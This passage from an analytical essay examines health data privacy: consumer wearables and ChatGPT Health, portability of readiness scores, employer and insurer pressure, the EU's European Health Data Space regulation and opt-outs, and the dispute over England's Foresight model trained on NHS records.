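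Most users don't read the privacy information closely. In *Self-monitoring of health* (Weinberger, Baumann and Maia, 2025), 20 of 21 German users of wearables and similar technology had skimmed it or not read it. All 21 considered themselves at least fairly tech-savvy, so lack of technical confidence is unlikely to be the main reason. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* (Pergolizzi, LeQuang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 106 users in which 53% did not know how their device handled their data.

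These samples are small, but studies of other health apps had similar findings. In *Uptake of Digital Health Interventions for Cardiometabolic Disease*, researchers watched British South Asian people install an app. Many accepted the terms without reading them or after a quick look. Five did not finish the installation, three of them because of concerns about permissions and privacy. In *Flowing data*, a study of menstrual tracking apps, one woman reported that her app had not renewed her consent in five years, although its privacy policy had changed.

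Watching people install an app is better evidence of whether they read the terms than asking them what they usually do. Most respondents in *Examining Canadian Smart Home Technology Users’ Perceptions of Privacy* said they read their devices' terms in detail. But many people with smart speakers in the same survey did not believe that the devices collected their personal information, which makes the claim hard to accept at face value.

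Users also can't learn from a policy whether the company follows it. Google had the best overall score in the review by Doherty and colleagues, yet in 2022 it paid $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 states that it had misled users about location tracking. Better summaries would help Elena understand OpenAI's promises, but only regulators or independent auditors could check whether the company keeps them.

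### Who controls a readiness score

Oura gives its users a daily readiness score, which is meant to show how well they have recovered and how much activity they can handle. Part of the calculation depends on heart rate variability, the small changes in time between heartbeats. A common way to measure it is

RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between successive intervals)

If four intervals last 1,000, 1,040, 1,010 and 1,030 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 20. Their squares average about 967, and the square root is about 31 milliseconds. Oura combines such measurements with sleep, temperature and activity data, using a formula it doesn't fully publish.

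| Layer | Example | Can Elena usually take it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Light reflected from her finger, many times a second | No |
| Measurements | Heart rate, sleep times, RMSSD | Mostly, though the detail varies |
| Score | Readiness of 78 out of 100 | From Oura's own export, but not necessarily through Apple Health |
| Formula | The weight given to poor sleep | No |

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may not receive a company's sleep score, or may show a different figure. So Elena could ask why her readiness was low and get an answer from an assistant that never received the score. Oura could also train new models on detailed readings that she can't give to a competitor. Many policies describe the data as the user's, so Pergolizzi and colleagues go too far when they state that manufacturers generally claim to own the data from their devices. But a company can control data without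 claiming to own them.

Doherty and colleagues rated 71% of the policies they reviewed as low risk on access, broadly meaning that users could get their personal data free and in a structured format. A policy can get this rating without offering the raw sensor signal.

HIPAA's right of access doesn't apply to a smart-ring maker that deals directly with consumers. Washington's act lets residents see the health data a company holds about them, which should include a readiness score. It doesn't require the company to provide the data in a format that another app can read. California's privacy law gives consumers rights to access their data and to receive it in a portable format. The state's attorney general has interpreted the access right to include inferences a company draws about a consumer, though the company can keep its formula secret.

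European law distinguishes more explicitly between measurements and the scores derived from them. Under the GDPR, people can ask to see both. The GDPR's portability right covers data they provided, which official guidance interprets to include wearable readings such as heart rate, but not assessments the company derived from them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied to connected devices since September 2025, also gives users access to device data but generally excludes what a company produces by analyzing it further. A European could therefore have a stronger right to move her heart readings to a rival company than a score based on them.

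That is a reasonable compromise for the formula, which cost Oura money to develop. It makes less sense for the score, because copying Elena's 78 to another app reveals very little about how Oura calculated it. The raw signal is harder to judge, because it would let another company check or improve on Oura's work but takes up far more storage and could make Elena easier to identify.

### Pressure from employers and insurers

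Sharing wearable data is less voluntary when refusing costs money. In 2018 West Virginia planned to make public employees, including teachers, earn points in a wellness app called Go365 or pay $25 more a month for health insurance and have a $500 higher deductible. Anger about the programme helped cause a statewide teachers' strike, and the state dropped the plan.

US law restricts such schemes without banning them. Employers may generally require medical information from staff only when it relates to the job, but they can collect it through voluntary wellness programmes. Federal health insurance rules let many programmes offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of cover, or $2,700 on a policy costing $9,000 a year. In 2017 a federal court found that the employment regulator had not justified its view that programmes with incentives this large were voluntary under disability law. The regulator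 later proposed a much lower limit but withdrew the proposal in 2021.

Life insurers have more freedom than health insurers to base prices on a person's health. John Hancock announced in 2018 that all its new life policies would include a wellness programme, with rewards for customers who reported healthy activity. Customers could decline to share tracker data, so this was milder than West Virginia's plan. But if most healthy customers share their data to get a discount, an insurer may start to treat people who keep theirs private as a worse risk and charge them more.

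Weinberger and colleagues reported that the German users favoured sharing data with research institutions over companies or insurers. An AI assistant could make that preference easier to get around. OpenAI's terms don't give Elena's employer access to her account, but an employer or life insurer could ask her for a one-page summary of her sleep, medicines and test results, which she would otherwise have to gather from several places. To refuse, she would need limits on what employers and insurers may ask for, whichever app produced the information, because a rule that protects only OpenAI's database would not cover the request.

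### The case for letting patients join their own data

Despite these risks, Elena has a strong reason to use the service. Her hospital, laboratory and ring maker each hold only part of her health data, and she has the most to gain from seeing it all. *HEALTH+* (Maiyya, Sharma and Kumar, 2025) describes how a patient with back pain may have to carry scans, referrals and reports between a family doctor, an imaging centre, a physiotherapist and a surgeon. The researchers propose a system for joining these records, so they have an interest in emphasising the problem, but anyone who has changed hospitals is likely to recognise it.

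Patients also seem willing to share data for their own care. In *User Experiences and Attitudes Toward Sharing Wearable Activity Tracker Data*, 94% of 413 respondents would give tracker data to a healthcare provider, though only 43% of the wider sample had done so directly. Jordan Dale, chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to use ChatGPT Health as long as they show him the conversation, according to *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026). He warns that answers go wrong when patients leave out context. Connecting a medical record should reduce that problem, although the record may still list a medicine the patient has stopped taking.

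In the WEAR-ME study, 196 of the 972 participants with normal results on a standard test for long-term blood sugar were insulin resistant. Changes in diet and exercise can often help at that stage, and a service that combined their wearable and blood data might have prompted some of them to get a proper test. The model's false alarms would also worry some healthy people.

There is less evidence that Health in ChatGPT itself benefits users. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that its newer models do better on tests designed with the help of hundreds of physicians. These reports show strong demand and improving answers, but not that people who connect their records become healthier.

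The argument from choice is strongest when the person sharing the data also benefits. Elena decides to connect her hospital record, gets an explanation of it, and can disconnect it at any time. All of Us volunteers, by comparison, give their data mainly to help other people. But connecting her record to get an explanation doesn't mean Elena agrees to let OpenAI train its next model on it, and ChatGPT can explain the record with training switched off. OpenAI could ask her about training separately when she connects her records, and treat no answer as a refusal. Some users would probably agree, for the same reason people join medical research.

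## Reuse of health data without individual consent in Europe and England

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), through which researchers, companies and governments can apply to reuse health data that hospitals, laboratories and app makers already hold. No one will have to ask patients for consent first, but patients can opt out, and a public authority must approve each use.

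### What the law makes available

The regulation lists 17 categories of data. Organisations that provide care, carry out health research, or develop health products or wellness apps must supply this data on request. Individual researchers and the smallest businesses are normally exempt.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 2027 | Countries must have named the authorities that will decide on requests |
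| March 2029 | Secondary use of medical records, registries, biobanks' health data, and data from medical devices and wellness apps |
| March 2031 | Secondary use of genomic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and behavioural data |
| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU may join |

A company that wants genomes, wearable data and medical records together must therefore wait until March 2031. The 2029 date applies to biobanks, but genomic data are listed separately, so a biobank can probably withhold DNA sequences until 2031.

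A wellness app that can send readings to a user's medical record needs the user's consent to do so, and the user can choose which types of data to send. But the app's maker may have to supply the same readings for secondary use unless the user has opted out. Oddly, users must agree before their doctor sees their step count, but not before a company does. This is partly defensible, because the company receives the readings without the user's name and countries may set stricter rules for app data.

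Companies can apply to use data for teaching, scientific research or improving care. Only public bodies can get data for public health, policymaking and official statistics. Scientific research includes the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", as long as the work aims to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. According to the recitals, which explain the law's binding articles, the research may be privately funded.

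The EHDS regulation forbids anyone who receives data through it to use them to choose job applicants, set insurance premiums or loan terms, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco and weapons. These bans are broader than GINA's in the United States, because they cover every kind of health data and every kind of insurance. But they apply only to data obtained through the EHDS, so they would not stop a life insurer from using a forecast it got elsewhere.

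### One request for genomes, wearables and records

Suppose a Dutch company wants to train a model that predicts heart failure, using the genomes, watch readings and medical records of people in Finland and Spain. It files one application, which the system forwards to both countries. Each country's health data access body, the public authority in charge of secondary use, then decides on access to that country's data.

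The company must explain its purpose and the expected benefit, name everyone who will see the data, and describe its safeguards. It also needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. The access body provides anonymous data if they are good enough for the purpose. The company has a strong case for coded individual records, though, because the model has to learn from each person's genome and heartbeat data together. The project needs an ethics review only if national law requires one.

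| Step | Normal time limit | With extensions |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a permit | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals, laboratories and app makers supply the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body prepares the data for use | 2 months | Longer if the body says so |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

Access takes far longer than at All of Us, but the extra months pay for a review of the project itself.

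The access body joins the data, replaces names with codes, and either keeps the key or leaves it with a trusted third party. Joining the data could be difficult because a hospital may identify patients by a national identity number, while a smartwatch maker may have only an email address.

National rules could also affect which data a company gets through the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Countries can no longer require consent for secondary use through the EHDS, but they may adopt "stricter measures and additional safeguards" for genomic, molecular, wellness-app and biobank data. That wording probably allows a consent rule for genomes. If Finland adopted such a rule and Spain did not, the company would get the genomes of Finns who had agreed and of Spaniards who had not objected. A model trained on both might work less well for Finns.

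The company's named staff work inside a secure computing environment, which logs what they do. The access body must check every download request to make sure no personal data leave. UK Biobank did not make this check before the 2026 listings. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, for up to ten more. If the company extracts personal data or tries to identify anyone, the access body can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

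### What may leave, and who has rights in it

The company can download only non-personal data, and any results it publishes must be anonymous. The regulation has no separate rule for model weights, so the access body would have to judge whether they count as personal data, most likely by the test in the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024. If they do, the model would have to stay in the secure processing environment. The access body must delete the health data within six months of the permit's expiry, and it would arguably have to delete that model too.

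The regulation also doesn't say who owns a trained model, so ordinary intellectual property law would apply and the company would usually control it. The other parties get less:

- Hospitals and app makers keep their trade secrets and intellectual property. The access body must refuse a request if it can't protect these adequately.
- The public gets the results, which the company must publish within 18 months of finishing the work. The regulation does not specify whether "results" include the weights, and a paper describing the model might be enough.
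- Patients get no share in the model. But if the company notices something significant about one person's health, it must tell the access body, which passes this back to the hospital. National law then decides how the patient or her doctor hears of it, and she can ask not to know.

Fees cover the cost of handling the request and preparing the data. According to the recitals, public hospitals should not charge for the original collection, so a company can build a commercial model from taxpayer-funded records without contributing to the cost of collecting them.

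### The argument from solidarity

Patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients. Supporters of reuse without consent argue that people who rely on this knowledge should let others learn from their records too, if the risk to them is small. On this view, sharing health data is somewhat like paying a tax that funds services everyone uses. The EHDS is a compromise between solidarity and individual choice because it lets people opt out, which taxpayers can't do.

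Complete data also help the people whom volunteer databases tend to miss. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 would have about 570 patients among 57 million people in England, but only five in a database the size of UK Biobank. The lead researcher on Foresight, an English AI project, says in pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'* that national data represent minority groups and people with rare diseases, who are "often excluded from research".

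Solidarity is a weaker reason to help a company that may sell the resulting product back to patients at a high price. The recitals say that secondary use should lead to products at "affordable and fair prices", but the articles on permitted purposes and permits set no conditions on price. Defenders can argue that excluding companies would delay the benefits, because companies develop most medicines and medical devices. That is a good reason to give companies access to the data, but it doesn't explain why they should owe so little in return. Access bodies may attach specific conditions to a permit and could perhaps use this power to require a fair price for public hospitals, although they are not obliged to.

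An opt-out doesn't fit people's preferences well. Most users in the Danish test of meta consent wanted to decide on each private commercial project. Under an opt-out, they would have to either refuse everything or allow projects they wanted to judge individually. The regulation doesn't require countries to let people refuse to share data with companies but still share it with universities.

### How far an opt-out reaches

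Anyone in the EU will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to change their mind later. Countries must provide a simple way to do this. But the access bodies don't have to notify each person when someone applies to use their data. They must publish applications soon after receiving them, and the permits and results later. Someone who followed these notices could opt out before the access body decided on an application. Hardly anyone will do this, judging by the Australian screening project, where most people never opened the page with their consent choices.

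Opting out also leaves earlier permits in place. If an access body grants the Dutch company a ten-year permit in May 2032 and a Spanish woman opts out that June, the company may keep using her data until 2042, and perhaps until 2052 if an extension counts as the same permit. If the company trains a model on her data in the meantime, the regulation doesn't require it to retrain the model without it.

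Countries may also let public health authorities, and organisations working for them, use the data of people who opted out, for example during an epidemic or for research of important public interest. These bodies may do so only if they can't get the data another way in time. The opt-out also works only if someone can find the person's data. An app maker that no longer needs to know who its users are doesn't have to keep their identities just so they can opt out.

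England has had a national opt-out since 2018, and about one patient in twenty has used it. Most people may approve of the reuse of their data, or most may never have heard of the opt-out. The timing of opt-outs favours the second explanation. In summer 2021, when the NHS planned to collect GP records centrally, more than a million people opted out in a single month, probably because they had heard the news rather than because their opinions had changed much. The government put the plan on hold.

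What people hear about the reuse of health data depends on where they get their news. Understanding Patient Data's *State Of The Nation Report* (2026), from a British group that studies public attitudes to health data, finds that stories about risk, including consent and opt-outs, appear in large national outlets such as the Daily Mail. Stories about benefits appear mostly in publications for doctors and health managers. Opt-out rates therefore partly reflect press coverage, and a low rate is poor evidence that people have agreed to the reuse of their data.

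### When coded data count as personal

All of these protections apply only to personal data, and it is not always clear whether pseudonymised data are personal. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in EDPS v SRB in September 2025.

The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It then replaced the names on some of the comments with codes and gave them to the accountancy firm Deloitte, without having told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU agencies, objected.

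The court ruled that coded data can be personal data for an agency that has the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. It also held that the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the data were personal for the agency when it collected the comments. The agency therefore could not justify failing to mention Deloitte on the grounds that Deloitte received only coded data.

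A hospital must generally tell patients which organisations will receive their coded records. But a company that receives the records directly from the hospital might argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to its copy. That argument would be fairly strong for a list of blood pressures but weak for whole genomes joined to dated diagnoses, because genealogy databases can help identify the patients.

The ruling changes less inside the EHDS, because the regulation already treats a company using coded records there as responsible for personal data. The company may bring its own datasets into the secure environment if it describes them in its application. A watch maker that brought in its customer data might be able to match the coded readings to its own customers. The law bans attempting such a match, but the ability alone could make the data personal for that company under the court's test.

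### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the draft would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under this change, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify anyone from it, even if a later recipient could. A data broker might then treat coded health records as outside the GDPR while selling them to a company able to identify the patients.

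The EU's data protection regulators opposed the change in February 2026. They said it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data and go further than the court had, according to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026). They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

Cyprus, which then chaired negotiations among national governments in the Council, removed the new definition in a draft of 20 February, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). France and Poland welcomed the removal in comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), although Poland remained open to another solution. The compromise text of 21 May also left the definition out. In June the proposal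 was still before the Council, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and the European Parliament must agree to any final version.

Dropping the amendment would not undo the court's ruling. Companies could still argue that coded data are not personal for them, but they would have to base that argument on their own circumstances.

### Foresight and England's patient records

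The EHDS does not cover England, but researchers there have already trained an AI model on the records of nearly the whole population without asking for their consent. Teams at University College London and King's College London trained the model, Foresight, on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people. The records included hospital admissions, emergency visits, vaccinations and GP data, but no genomes or wearable data. Foresight treats a patient's history as a sequence of coded events and learns to predict the next one, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word. An earlier version used the records of 1.5 million patients at one London hospital.

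The researchers hoped the model would help doctors act earlier and in some cases save lives, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. They trained it inside NHS England's secure environment, and their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), state that industry partners could not see the data or the model, or influence the research questions. The usual complaint about commercial gain was therefore much weaker here than it would be for the Dutch company.

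GPs had supplied their patients' data for Covid research, and they objected to NHS England using it to train an AI model. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said it had not known about this use. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for GPs, shared the concern and said in June 2025 that it wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). A joint committee of the two organisations asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

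The GPs had the better argument about whether the project was Covid research. According to the researchers' slides, Foresight can predict any outcome in its vocabulary and could be used for purposes such as preventive care and simulated clinical trials. A general forecasting model is hard to describe as Covid research just because it also covers the pandemic years. Still, there was some basis for the description. The pandemic affected the treatment of many other illnesses, and a model needs long medical histories to learn how. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic.

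### Where the project stands in 2026

Foresight was still on hold in 2026. In August some of the researchers published a preprint about it that contains no results from the secure environment. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) explains that the team had not asked for any results to be checked and released before the pause. medConfidential is very hostile to the project, but it reasonably asks what the early claims of success were based on. The absence of results also means that the controls on exports worked. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the model is accurate enough to be worth the dispute.

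The rule behind the GPs' objection changed in 2026, when a new government direction allowed wider reuse of the GP data collected for Covid, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which presents this as a broken promise. Such a direction can make later projects lawful, but patients who were told in 2020 that the data were for Covid research did not agree to the wider use.

### Why opting out did not stop it

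England has two opt-outs, and neither would have kept a patient entirely out of Foresight.

| Opt-out | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GP opt-out | The GP record leaving the practice for research or planning | Hospital, vaccination and registry data |
| National opt-out | Use of confidential, identifiable records for research or planning | Data that the NHS treats as de-identified |
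| EHDS opt-out (from 2029) | Use under new permits | Earlier permits, and cases where a national exception applies |

According to ZME Science, the project excluded the GP records of people who had refused to share them, but it could still use records of their hospital visits and vaccinations. As with other trained models, opting out after training would not change the model's weights.

The exception for de-identified data is especially hard to justify in this case. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, accepted that with such detailed data nobody could be completely certain "that somebody couldn't be spotted". The exception assumes that patients can't be recognised, so it doesn't protect those who opt out because they fear they could be. medConfidential proposes a simpler rule. Researchers would leave out everyone who has objected, and the NHS App would show other patients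 how their data are used. If about 5% of people stayed out, some 54 million records would remain for the model, though the loss could matter for the rarest diseases.

GPs' objection halted the whole Foresight project in 2025, which no individual patient could have done by opting out. GPs had this power because they are legally responsible for the records they hold and NHS England needs their cooperation. They don't always use it for patients' benefit. In May 2026, the BMA urged GPs to stop sharing data with outside organisations as part of a dispute over their contract (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*).

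European doctors will find it harder to stop a data project they object to. Once an access body has issued a permit, a hospital that withholds data to obstruct the project can be fined for each day of delay. The access body can revoke the permit if the company using the data breaks the rules, but not because doctors or patients dislike a lawful use. Inoue and Viberg Johansson want the European Health Data Space (EHDS) to hold institutions accountable for what happens after access. That would help address misuse, but Foresight's problem arose earlier, when someone decided that a general model counted as Covid research. Under the EHDS, the access body will make such decisions when it reviews the application, usually before the people whose data would be used have heard of the project.
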